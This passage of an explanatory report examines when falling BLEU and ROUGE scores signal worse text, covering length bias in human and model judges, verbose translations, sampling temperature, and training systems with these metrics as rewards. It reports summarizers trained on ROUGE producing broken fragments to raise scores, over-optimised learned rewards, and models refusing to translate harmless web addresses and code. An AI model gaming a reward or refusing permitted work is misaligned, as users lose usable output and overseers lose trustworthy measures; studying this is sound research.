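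The summary study can't separate the effects of length, wording and house style, because all three differed between systems. The translation experiment changed only the selection rule and kept the system, source sentences and references the same, so it is better evidence that a system's BLEU can fall while its output improves. Neither study made text longer or more varied while keeping everything else constant, so neither can show how much better a text becomes for a given fall in its score.

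### Expert judgements of newer models

Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro translate 20 ancient Greek passages by the physician Galen. Specialists in ancient medicine marked the errors in all 60 translations without using a reference. They used a version of MQM that subtracts the penalty points per 100 words from 100, so higher scores are better in this study.

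Ten passages came from *On Mixtures*, a work on medical theory with two published English translations, and ten from a book of drug recipes that nobody had translated into English. One of the researchers wrote a reference translation for the recipe passages. The models had serious trouble with three of these, mostly because of rare names for plants and minerals. Without those three, the average expert score was 93.1 for the recipe book and 95.2 for *On Mixtures*, but BLEU was still 47% lower for the recipe book.

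The gap between expert and BLEU scores is wider for some individual translations. The experts gave Claude's version of one recipe-book passage 97.9, but its BLEU score was 13.8 out of 100. They gave GPT-5's version of the same passage 95.7, and its BLEU score was 9.1. By the usual rules of thumb, BLEU scores this low suggest a hardly usable translation.

BLEU's error doesn't explain the whole difference between the two books' scores, however. *On Mixtures* had two references and the recipe book only one, and an extra reference raises BLEU. Zainaldin and colleagues also think it likely that the language models saw the published translations of *On Mixtures* during training and repeated some of their phrases, although the output was far from a copy. BLEU scores of 17 for one book and 33 for the other are therefore weak evidence of which one the models translated better.

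BLEU agrees better with the experts when the models are compared on the same book. For the recipe book, the average BLEU scores were 15.7 for GPT-5, 16.7 for Claude and 19.0 for Gemini, and the experts' scores were 74.9, 81.2 and 83.4. For *On Mixtures*, GPT-5 came last on both measures, while Claude and Gemini tied on BLEU and the experts scored Gemini slightly higher. With only three models, this agreement could easily be luck, but low scores can still put systems in the right order.

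For single passages, no automatic metric distinguished good translations from slightly better ones. Across the 30 translations of *On Mixtures*, the correlation with the experts' scores was −0.08 for BLEU and −0.07 for COMET. For the recipe book, where some translations were terrible, the correlations were 0.42 and 0.62.

The experts gave GPT-5's translation of the worst passage a score of 0, but its COMET score was 73.3, not far below the recipe book's average of 76.3. A team that used COMET to check whether a fall in BLEU was harmless could have missed a translation full of critical errors.

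Overlap scores and experts mostly agreed on computer-written descriptions of tissue samples in *WILSON* (Alfasly, Uegami and colleagues, 2026). The paper compares WILSON, a model trained on images and reports from the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, with two existing models, PRISM and PRISM2. On 1,000 samples from the same clinic, ROUGE-1 was 0.371 for WILSON, 0.231 for PRISM2 and 0.142 for PRISM. Five pathologists rated descriptions of 50 samples from 0 to 10, and the average ratings were 5.76 for WILSON, 5.41 for PRISM2 and 3.62 for PRISM.

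WILSON's ROUGE-1 was 61% higher than PRISM2's. The pathologists also rated WILSON higher, but the difference was small and not statistically significant. WILSON was trained on Mayo Clinic reports and PRISM2 was not, so familiarity with their style probably explains part of WILSON's lead in ROUGE. On 50 samples from another source, the two models' ROUGE-1 scores were almost identical, at 0.214 and 0.215.

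Alfasly and colleagues also used BERTScore, which compares word embeddings instead of the words themselves. WILSON had the highest BERTScore recall and the lowest precision, which they attribute to longer descriptions with content that the references lack. These descriptions didn't lower its ROUGE-1 score overall, because they also matched more of the reference. Longer text can therefore score higher and get better ratings when the references are detailed enough.

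### Overlap scores and neural metrics

When human ratings are too expensive, researchers often compare an overlap score with a neural metric instead. *Evaluating Prompt Scope and Demonstration Similarity in Local LLM Machine Translation* (Arcan, 2026) compared language models small enough to run on a home computer with dedicated translation systems, using 1,012 English sentences and nine target languages. The overlap score was chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts words and word pairs.

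For each language, Arcan compared the best language model with the dedicated system that had the highest chrF++. The table shows the language model's score minus the dedicated system's.

| Target language | Difference in chrF++ (out of 100) | Difference in COMET (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| French | −3.63 | +0.003, not significant |
| German | −5.16 | −0.005, not significant |
| Danish | −10.03 | −0.025 |
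| Swedish | −9.40 | −0.027 |

All four differences in chrF++ are statistically significant. For French and German, COMET scores didn't show the same differences, which suggests that the language models' translations were about as good but shared less wording with the references. For Danish and Swedish, the dedicated system scored higher on both metrics, so the language models' lower overlap probably reflects worse translations.

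The French and German results partly depend on which dedicated system the language model is compared with. Arcan chose the one with the best chrF++, which wasn't the one with the best COMET. In both languages, another dedicated system, NLLB-1.3B, had a higher COMET than the language model. For German, the scores were 0.862 for NLLB-1.3B, 0.847 for the chosen system and 0.842 for the language model. Arcan collected no human ratings, so there is no direct evidence about which metric's ranking was correct.

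Larger comparisons come from the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs yearly competitions for translation systems and for the metrics that score them. The 2025 metrics competition covered 16 language pairs and about 20 translation systems for each. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared the metrics with human annotations in two ways. One test measured whether a metric identified the better of two translation systems, and large language models used as judges did best on it.

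The other test was whether a metric correctly ranked translations of the same passage. YiSi, chrF and BERTScore did best, ahead of trained metrics that had led in recent years. All three compare the output with a reference, and chrF measures only overlap. Lavie and colleagues found this surprising and said it needs further analysis. The result doesn't vindicate BLEU, which was tested but wasn't in the leading group, but it does show that overlap with a new human translation can still contain information that newer metrics miss.

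The organisers don't treat automatic scores as final. In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) warned that their automatic ranking, which human evaluation would replace, might favour systems that use MBR decoding or choose among candidates with a quality metric. For the following year, WMT (2026) planned to have people judge every system except obviously bad outliers, instead of first dropping weak systems based on automatic scores. The organisers' paper on that year's metrics is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators", as cited in *Hy-MT3* (2026), which describes a family of translation models.

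References had also become scarcer. According to the WMT (2026) task description, only some language pairs would have them, and the references would be machine translations that people had corrected or that an automatic process had selected and reviewed. Such references favour the system that produced the original translation, so another system could produce a better translation in different words and still score lower.

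## When is a falling score a sign of worse text?

Readers preferred GPT-3's news summaries to others that scored higher on ROUGE and BLEU. This is evidence against the scores only if the readers judged well, and their preferences are also just a proxy for quality. Readers tend to prefer longer texts, sometimes even when those texts are no better. Added text can also be a fault, and then the score should fall.

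### Length and people's ratings

Sun and colleagues had workers rate six systems' summaries of 60 news articles on a scale from 1 to 7. Across the six systems, average summary length had a correlation of 0.96 with ratings of informativeness, which is how well a summary captures the key points.

To keep the summarization method constant, Sun and colleagues also had workers rate summaries that copied an article's opening sentences up to one of four word limits.

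| Average words | Informativeness | Verbosity rating (higher means less verbose) |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 4.13 | 4.58 |
| 53 | 4.55 | 4.35 |
| 75 | 4.94 | 4.42 |
| 93 | 5.22 | 4.32 |

Informativeness ratings rose by more than a point. The workers also rated the longest summaries as slightly more verbose than the shortest, but the verbosity ratings for summaries of intermediate length followed no clear pattern. The workers evidently noticed the extra content much more than the extra words.

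Sun and colleagues then divided each system's informativeness rating by the rating for opening sentences of the same length. The system with the shortest summaries, at 31 words, moved from last place to first, and the system that copies an article's first three sentences fell from first to fifth. The ratios aren't reliable, though. The three copied sentences should have scored about 1, since they were compared with opening sentences of the same length, but they scored 0.67 because the workers gave higher ratings in the second experiment. At most, the ratios show that a ranking based on human ratings can depend on length as heavily as one based on ROUGE.

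### Votes on chatbot answers

Much larger collections of votes now come from websites and apps where people compare two chatbot answers without knowing which models wrote them. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes one such collection, in which an answer won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than the other answer and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer.

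Scale AI ranks models with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and calculates its chance of winning from the difference. To adjust for length, the company adds a second term:

> chance that A beats B = σ(strength of A − strength of B + g × difference in length)

Here σ(x) is 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability, and g is the effect of length estimated from the votes. LMSYS (2024) had already used this method for a similar leaderboard. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), Arena.ai's leaderboard has adjusted for style by default since May 2025. On Scale AI's leaderboard, adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Both models tend to write long answers.

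Like the length corrections for ROUGE, this adjustment can remove some real quality. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems that research legal questions, answer length had a correlation of about 0.7 with accuracy across models, probably because more capable models tended to write more. But GPT-5.5 had the second-highest accuracy with answers of only about 990 words, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote about 2,320. The experts' reference answers averaged 536 words. Against a reference of that length, ROUGE-1 F1 can't exceed about 0.70 for a 990-word answer or 0.38 for a 2,320-word one, however accurate the answer is.

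Comparing answers from the same model avoids some of this confusion. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) related people's ratings to measurable features of the answers. After adjustment for the question, the model and the answer's position, an increase of one standard deviation in length went with 5.56 more rating points, compared with 1.93 for lists and headings. Longer answers also tended to get higher ratings when people compared two answers by the same model, so the preference doesn't come only from better models writing more. But the preference is weak in any single case, since the measured features together predicted the preferred answer in only 54.8% of 17,908 such pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

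Even this comparison can't show whether people liked the length or the content that came with it. In an extreme case from *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers generated pairs of outputs intended to differ in quality. The intended better output was also longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, and people chose it 66.9% of the time. Always picking the longer text would have identified the intended better output almost every time, without any judgement of quality. In a follow-up, the researchers reversed which output was longer, but they warn that regenerating a text to a target length may also change its quality.

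*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that when people compared answers to clinical questions, the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones. But people's preferences were negatively associated with ratings on the safety-critical parts of the assessment. So if a medical chatbot starts writing longer answers that win more votes but score lower on ROUGE, the votes alone are poor evidence that it has improved.

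Varied vocabulary may affect votes as well. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed about 137,000 French votes on 116 models. Of the features it measured, bold text and vocabulary variety had the most stable associations with votes, and the one for vocabulary didn't depend much on length. Readers may enjoy varied prose, which is a benefit, but their votes don't directly measure its accuracy.

### Language models as judges

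Many teams use a language model instead of a person to choose the better text. These judges have their own length biases, which have changed over time. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, language models and people both favoured longer responses, but the measured bias was larger for the models (17.3%) than for people (12.9%).

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no preference for longer answers in 21 language models used as judges. The models judged 2,391 pairs of chatbot answers that experts had already compared, and the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every model. However, a judge that rewards useful detail and penalizes padding could also show a correlation near zero, because the two effects can cancel out.

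An experiment that adds only padding can separate the two. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) used 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4-Turbo lengthened one answer in each pair with redundant phrases. The judges had instructions to ignore length. The table shows how many verdicts per 100 changed, beyond the number that change when the same judge answers again.

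| Judge | Padding in the worse answer | Padding in the better answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 16 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 1 | 14 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | 17 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 19 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo often switched to the worse answer when padding made that answer longer. Padding hardly affected the five judges from 2026 when it was added to an answer they had already judged worse, but they often rejected the better answer once it was padded.

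Lukassen and colleagues count this as a bias, but the newer judges may sometimes have been right. The original answers differed mainly in clarity, and redundant phrases make an answer less clear. Nobody checked whether people would still have preferred the better answer once padding was added.

Reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, also differ in whether they favour concise or verbose answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often such models scored a correct answer above an incorrect one on school maths problems. AllenAI-Llama-8B did so 81% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 56% when it was verbose. DeBERTa did so 50% of the time when the correct answer was concise and 84% when it was verbose.

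A judge's preference for longer text is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the judge tends to favor or penalize length. If a judge that tends to penalize padding still prefers the longer version, the added words probably contain something useful, but the same preference from GPT-3.5 Turbo would be much weaker evidence.

### Translations with refusals and comments

Sometimes the extra text isn't part of the requested output. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined translations by eight language models in the 2024 WMT competition. Some outputs contained a refusal to translate, several alternative translations, or comments on word choice. Gemini-1.5-Pro produced such outputs most often, while GPT-4 and Aya23 almost never did.

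Claude-3.5 was especially likely to refuse to translate text it treated as harmful or copyrighted, while Gemini-1.5-Pro and Mistral-Large refused material such as web addresses, emojis and computer code. The models mostly added comments and alternatives when the source text was short and gave too little context. Of the outputs with commentary, 83% offered several translations, usually with hints about when to use each one.

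Briakou and colleagues then removed every source passage for which any of the eight models had produced such an output, less than 13% of the passages in each language. They compared the models before and after the removal using MetricX, a neural metric. For each language, they identified a top group of models whose differences weren't statistically significant. Gemini-1.5-Pro was in this group for two of the eight languages before the removal and six after.

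Human evaluation of the German translations changed in the same direction. The table gives MQM scores, where lower is better.

| Model | All passages | Affected passages removed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 2.20 | 1.36 |
| Claude-3.5 | 2.28 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Mistral-Large | 1.93 | 1.82 |
| Aya23 | 3.09 | 3.10 |

The extra text and refusals probably explain most of Gemini's improvement. If the removed passages had just been harder to translate, the scores of GPT-4 and Aya23 would likely have improved too, but they barely changed. Gemini's score of 1.36 was the best, though four other models were in the same top group.

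Word overlap can't explain the lower scores here, since MetricX is a neural metric and professional evaluators penalized the same outputs. The evaluators often marked these outputs as additions, omissions or "non-translation", with penalties of 5 to 25 points. Briakou and colleagues argue that this treatment is inconsistent and unfair to the more verbose models.

Whether the penalty is fair depends on what the user needs. Suppose the reference translation of a short greeting is "see you later", and a system outputs "see you later or until next time or catch you soon". Its ROUGE-1 F1 is 6/14, or 0.43, compared with 1 for "see you later" alone. A language student may well prefer the longer answer, because the right choice depends on who is speaking. But if a program inserts the translation directly into subtitles, the viewer sees all three versions, so the output is unusable.

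The competition asked for one translation, so by its rules the extra versions failed to follow the task. A refusal fails almost anyone who needed the text translated, even if there was a good reason for it. Calling both "verbosity" hides this difference, and the corrected scores don't show how much of Gemini's loss came from each.

An easy remedy for some of these cases is to tell the model to output only the translation, which Briakou and colleagues found works quite well. But this instruction may not prevent refusals, and it also removes comments that a user would have found helpful.

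### Temperature and the limits of variety

Varied wording can lower a score harmlessly, as when a system sometimes writes "start" instead of "begin". But the usual ways of making a model's wording more varied also make it choose more bad words. The most common setting for this is the sampling temperature, t. Before choosing each word, the system raises the probability p of every candidate word to the power 1/t and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

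> new probability of a word = p^(1/t) / (sum of p^(1/t) over all candidate words)

At a temperature of t = 1, the probabilities stay the same. A lower temperature favours the most likely words, and as t approaches zero the system always picks the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. A higher temperature gives unlikely words a better chance. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.69 to "begin", 0.30 to "start" and 0.01 to a word that makes no sense.

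| Temperature | "begin" | "start" | Nonsensical word | Chance of at least one nonsensical word in 30 such choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.0002 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.690 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.370 | 0.068 | 88% |

Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 makes "start" about 25% more likely and the nonsensical word almost seven times as likely. Both words reduce the overlap with a reference that says "begin", but only the nonsensical one makes the text worse.

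*Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation* (Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues, 2020) measured how the quality of generated text depends on the probability the model assigns to it. The researchers gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the first 20 words of a text and had it write the next 30 tokens. In one test, 146 workers rated 100 continuations of widely varying probability on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality".

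Average ratings rose as the continuations became more probable, up to a log probability of about −58, and then fell. Over 30 tokens, −58 corresponds to an average probability of roughly one in seven per token. For example, given a text about a company's phone menu, a continuation with a log probability of −229 was a jumble of names and letters, one at −86 was a reasonable sentence about people still being told to change their telephone number, and one at −23 repeated the opening text.

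Zhang and colleagues call the drop in quality among the most probable texts the likelihood trap. It helps explain why using the neural metric to choose sentences in the translation experiment could improve on beam search, even though the chosen sentences were much less probable. Ordinary sampling rarely produces text in this range, and fewer than 0.5% of GPT-2's samples were above the turning point. Systems reach it mainly by searching for the most probable text.

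In the main experiment, with almost 10,000 samples and more than 38,000 paired ratings, unmodified random sampling gave the most diverse output and the lowest quality. Restricting the choice of words generally improved the ratings but reduced diversity. A team that raises the temperature and sees BLEU fall therefore has good reason to suspect that some of the fall reflects worse text. The exact turning point is unlikely to apply to current models, which assign probabilities differently. The experiment also tested free continuation of a text rather than translation or summarization.

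BLEU can also fall when text becomes too predictable. In *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation*, Nguyen (2021) fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 on the Harry Potter novels and had them continue passages. A story has no single correct continuation, so Nguyen used BLEU to compare each output with a large collection of human-written text.

As Nguyen restricted the models to likelier words, BLEU and two quality scores based on the text's probability all improved at first. At greedy and nearly greedy settings, BLEU fell while the other two kept improving. Nguyen compares this reversal with the likelihood trap and takes it as a reason to trust BLEU here. The thesis includes no human ratings of its own, so the comparison with human judgement relies on Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

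When a falling score reflects worse text, repetition is the likely cause. With greedy decoding, one model wrote "I'm not going to tell you what happened" again and again. On average, 58.4% of the four-token sequences in its output were duplicates, compared with 0.7% in human text. Repetition can improve a score based on probability, because a phrase becomes easier to predict each time it recurs. BLEU instead penalizes the extra copies by clipping their counts.

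When the same model sampled only from the most likely words that together made up 90% of the probability, duplicates dropped to 1.0%. So moving away from greedy decoding can improve both BLEU and the text, but moving much further can make both worse.

### Errors that cost the same as rewording

Invented facts, drift from the task, repetition, harmless rewording and useful detail all lower BLEU and ROUGE in the same way, by producing n-grams that the reference lacks. The council example, with the reference "the council approved the new bridge on Monday", shows how exactly the effects of harmful and harmless changes on the score can match.

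| Output | What changed | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the council backed the new bridge on Monday | Harmless paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| the council rejected the new bridge on Monday | Serious error | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| the council approved the new bridge on Monday after a long debate | True detail | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| the council approved the new bridge on Monday despite a police warning | Invented fact | 0.80 | 0.61 |
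| the council approved the new bridge on Monday what do you think | Drift from the task | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| the council approved the new bridge on Monday on Monday on Monday | Repetition | 0.80 | 0.61 |

"Backed" and "rejected" each replace one word in the same position, so they break the same two-, three- and four-word sequences. Each of the four longer outputs adds four words but no matches. Because of clipping, the extra copies of "on Monday" count as non-matches, just like words that aren't in the reference.

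The size of the drop in score doesn't reflect how serious the change is either. Changing a single verb lowers BLEU slightly more than adding four words, whether the new verb keeps the meaning or reverses it. Under the MQM rules in the translation experiment, "rejected" would probably count as a major error worth 5 points, and "backed" would receive no penalty.

The score may not fall when a system invents facts. BRIO invented details in its summaries of the BBC articles but still had the highest ROUGE and BLEU scores, probably because it imitated the style of the references.

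## What happens when a system is trained to raise BLEU or ROUGE?

A developer can train a system to write text that scores well on BLEU or ROUGE. Ordinary training instead raises the probability of each word of the reference in turn, which penalises a harmless synonym as well as a factual error. BLEU and ROUGE score whole outputs by counting matches with the reference, so a tiny change in the system's parameters usually leaves the output and its score the same. Researchers therefore can't use the usual method of calculating which small changes would raise the score. They use reinforcement learning, in which the system produces different outputs and learns from their scores.

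### From score to reward

Each round of training has three steps:

1. The system samples one or more outputs for an input.
2. A program scores each output against the reference. The score is the reward.
3. The program compares each reward with a baseline, such as the average reward for that input. It then adjusts the system's parameters to make outputs above the baseline more likely and outputs below it less likely.

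In the earlier example, the system varies between "begin" and "start" as human translators do. "Begin" receives an average reward of 0.7, "start" receives 0.3, and the baseline is 0.58. Training therefore makes "begin" gradually more likely, until the system hardly ever writes "start".

The adjustment applies to the whole output, so if a summary with two good sentences and a broken one scores above the baseline, the broken sentence becomes more likely too.

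Training also depends on scores for single texts, where BLEU and ROUGE are least reliable. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) examined human ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles. It found that ROUGE scores were hardly any help in identifying the individual summaries people liked, although they correlate well with human judgement when researchers compare whole systems.

### Google's translation system

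*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a network that learned first from human translations and then by reinforcement learning. BLEU works badly on single sentences, so the researchers used a substitute, GLEU, as the reward. GLEU counts the runs of one to four words that the output shares with the reference, then divides by the total number of these runs in the output or the reference, whichever is larger. The output "On Monday the council backed the bridge" has 22 runs and its reference has 26. Eight match, so GLEU is 8/26, or 0.31.

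GLEU removes BLEU's incentive to pad short outputs. Adding words that don't match the reference leaves GLEU unchanged until the output is as long as the reference, and lowers it after that.

For English–French, reinforcement learning raised the average BLEU of single models from 38.95 to 39.92. For English–German, BLEU rose by about 0.4 on the development texts but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 on the test texts. The researchers then combined eight English–French models and had people rate 500 translations on a scale from 0 to 6.

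| English–French translation | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural system before reinforcement learning | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural system after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translator | – | 4.82 |

Between the older system and the first neural one, each additional BLEU point came with about 0.18 rating points. At that rate, the 0.81 BLEU points gained from reinforcement learning should have added about 0.14, but the rating fell by 0.02. The researchers point out that the sample was small and that raters may not notice such a small gain in BLEU. They also say BLEU may not match perceived quality. Because of these doubts, they left reinforcement learning out of their experiments on Google's much larger production data.

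A simpler method could also produce some of the BLEU gain from reinforcement learning. Beam search tends to favour short translations, so the researchers adjusted it to correct for length and to cover the whole source sentence. On the French development texts, these adjustments raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4 before reinforcement learning, but only from 32.0 to 32.2 afterwards. Reinforcement learning therefore added 1.7 points with the plain search and 0.8 with the adjusted one. According to the researchers, the adjustments helped less after reinforcement learning because the system had already learned not to translate too little or too much of the source.

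### News summaries trained on ROUGE

The harm was much clearer in summarization. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained three versions of a summarizer on CNN and Daily Mail articles. One learned only from the references, one was then trained further by reinforcement learning with ROUGE-L as the reward, and one combined both kinds of training. For 100 articles, five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance.

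| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both combined | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The version trained for ROUGE had the highest ROUGE scores and by far the worst readability. Its summaries often broke into fragments near the end. One summary, about a Formula 1 race, starts with two sound sentences but later contains "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and the one-word sentences "In." and "And." That summary had a ROUGE-1 score of 50.0, compared with 41.6 for the references-only version's summary of the same article and 44.0 for the combined version's.

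The fragments probably arise because added words can raise F1 if their match rate is just over half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, a stray name or a common word such as "in" needs only about a 20% chance of extending the shared sequence to be worth adding, even if it leaves the sentence incomplete.

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The summaries almost always reached the maximum length, often ending in the middle of a sentence. These systems scored only about 0.15 on ROUGE-2, so by the same rule an added word pair needs only about an 8% chance of matching to raise the score. Training on a score that is hard to raise can therefore encourage longer output than training on an easier one.

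Training on both the references and ROUGE kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1 and produced the highest ratings. The references consist mostly of complete sentences, so learning from them makes fragments less likely. However, the combined version was rated only slightly higher than the version trained on references alone, and this difference was much smaller than the drop in ratings from training on ROUGE alone.

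A team that judged only by ROUGE would have chosen the version with the fragments. *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019) argues that using ROUGE as both the reward and the evaluation probably amplifies the metric's flaws.

Another way to protect readability is to limit what reinforcement learning can change. *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018) used reinforcement learning to select sentences from the article and left the rewriting to a separate network. In a comparison on 100 articles, people found its summaries more readable and relevant than those of the earlier Pointer-Generator system.

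### Selection by ROUGE and by a learned reward

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested whether a reward based on people's choices works better than ROUGE. They had people compare pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts and used almost 65,000 comparisons to train reward models that predict which summary a person would prefer.

Stiennon and colleagues compared the rewards using best-of-N selection, which needs no further training. A model writes N summaries of a post, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. A larger N optimises the score more strongly. They tried values of N up to 2,048 and had people compare the selected summaries with human-written references.

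Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries at first, but their quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than with any of the learned rewards. Quality also fell faster as N increased further. The candidates came from the same model each time and only the selection rule changed, so this is strong evidence that ROUGE was the weaker target.

ROUGE also became less informative as the summaries improved. It matched people's choices between two summaries about 57% of the time when both came from models trained only on references. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, that fell to about 50%, no better than guessing. The reward models still matched people's choices 62% of the time.

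The learned reward had limits too. Stiennon and colleagues trained models with increasing pressure to raise an early reward model's score. People liked the summaries better at first, but later their preferences fell well below the reward model's predictions. Eventually a higher predicted preference went with a lower real one. To limit this, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the reward:

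> reward = reward model's score − β × log(output's probability under the new model / its probability under the original model)

The penalty grows as an output becomes more likely than it was under the original model, and β sets its strength. A developer could add the same penalty to a BLEU or ROUGE reward.

The learned reward was also biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Models trained on this reward produced longer summaries than the references. After a statistical adjustment for length, people preferred the largest model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time, roughly 5 percentage points less than without the adjustment.

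### BLEU as a reward for following instructions

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to follow general instructions with BLEU as the reward. The results were close to those with a learned reward, which was surprising given the earlier work.

They first tested whether BLEU scores could predict which of two chatbot answers people voted for. They took about 900 pairs of answers from a public voting site, leaving out ties, and had other language models write reference answers. They counted the answer with the higher BLEU score as the predicted winner.

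| Method of choosing the better answer | Agreement with people's votes |
|---|---|
| Always the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference each by five strong models | 74.2% |
| Smaller reward model (8 billion parameters) | 76.7% |
| Larger reward model (27 billion parameters) | 75.6% or 77.6% |

BLEU with five references agreed with 74.2% of votes. The paper reports the larger reward model's agreement as 75.6% in its introduction and 77.6% in its results, so BLEU was either 1.4 or 3.4 points behind. With only one reference, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o, BLEU agreed with more than 72% of votes. In a larger sample, BLEU did best on writing and code and poorly on mathematics, where two correct solutions can look very different.

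Agreement was lower when the references and answers differed more in length, with a correlation of −0.78 across the models that wrote references. Gemini's references were on average 4.5 times as long as the answers, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suspect that the many unmatched phrases in long texts obscure the useful matches.

The brevity penalty probably contributes too. Making an answer 10% longer raises the brevity penalty factor by about 50% if the reference is 4.5 times as long as the answer, but by only 16% if it is 1.6 times as long. With very long references, BLEU therefore depends heavily on which answer is longer, and always choosing the longer answer agrees with only 65.1% of votes.

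Chang and colleagues started with 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks. For each model, they kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers before training had the lowest BLEU. The model then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and training made those with above-average BLEU more likely. The references were a mixture of human-written and model-written answers from an existing collection. The table shows average scores on four tests of instruction following, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge.

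| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (for Llama, basic fine-tuning) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the references, as many steps as reinforcement learning | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with the smaller reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |

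Training Qwen2.5-7B with BLEU as the reward improved it almost 90% as much as training it with a reward model. Random rewards raised the same model's score only to 35.3, so the improvement wasn't just a side effect of further training. BLEU also takes much less computation than a reward model's score.

With equal numbers of training steps, fine-tuning scored higher than BLEU training for both Qwen models. BLEU training was well ahead for Qwen2.5-7B after one pass through the prompts, but fine-tuning takes far fewer steps per pass. The experiment shows that BLEU can be a usable reward, but not that a team which already has good references gains much by training with BLEU instead of fine-tuning.

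### Human ratings, length and accuracy

Chang and colleagues also had two annotators compare 120 pairs of answers, one from the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B and one from the version trained with the reward model. One annotator found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other annotator found this in 52.5%.

These percentages count ties as successes for BLEU. The second annotator preferred the reward model's version in 57 pairs and judged the other 63 to be ties or wins for BLEU. If more than six of those were ties, this annotator preferred the reward model's version more often than the BLEU-trained one. Both annotators co-wrote the paper, but they had not set up the comparison or seen any outputs beforehand, and they didn't know which model wrote which answer. They agreed only moderately. The comparison is decent evidence that BLEU training didn't ruin the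 text, but weak evidence that the two versions were equally good.

BLEU training didn't lead to padding either. The BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B wrote 686 tokens on average in the four tests, compared with 947 after one pass of fine-tuning and 554 after training with the reward model. The rates of repeated phrases were 15.5%, 20.1% and 13.2%, respectively. Llama's answers were shortest but most repetitive after BLEU training.

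The answers did become more alike in how they began. BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-3B started 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a word the original model rarely used. The word appears in fewer than 1% of the references, so Chang and colleagues doubt that the model was exploiting BLEU. They think reinforcement learning amplified a slight existing tendency. After training with the reward model instead, 70.6% of answers began with "Sure!"

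On creative tasks, the BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 66.7, close to the 67.2 of the version trained with the reward model. But the judge rated the quality of single answers, so the test can't show whether repeated requests for a story would produce different stories.

The BLEU-trained model was also somewhat more accurate. On three sets of factual questions, evidence from web searches supported 63.9%, 84.9% and 49.4% of its claims, compared with 56.0%, 81.6% and 45.0% for the version trained with the reward model. BLEU may help because names, dates and numbers are hard to reword.

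### Length control in other recent work

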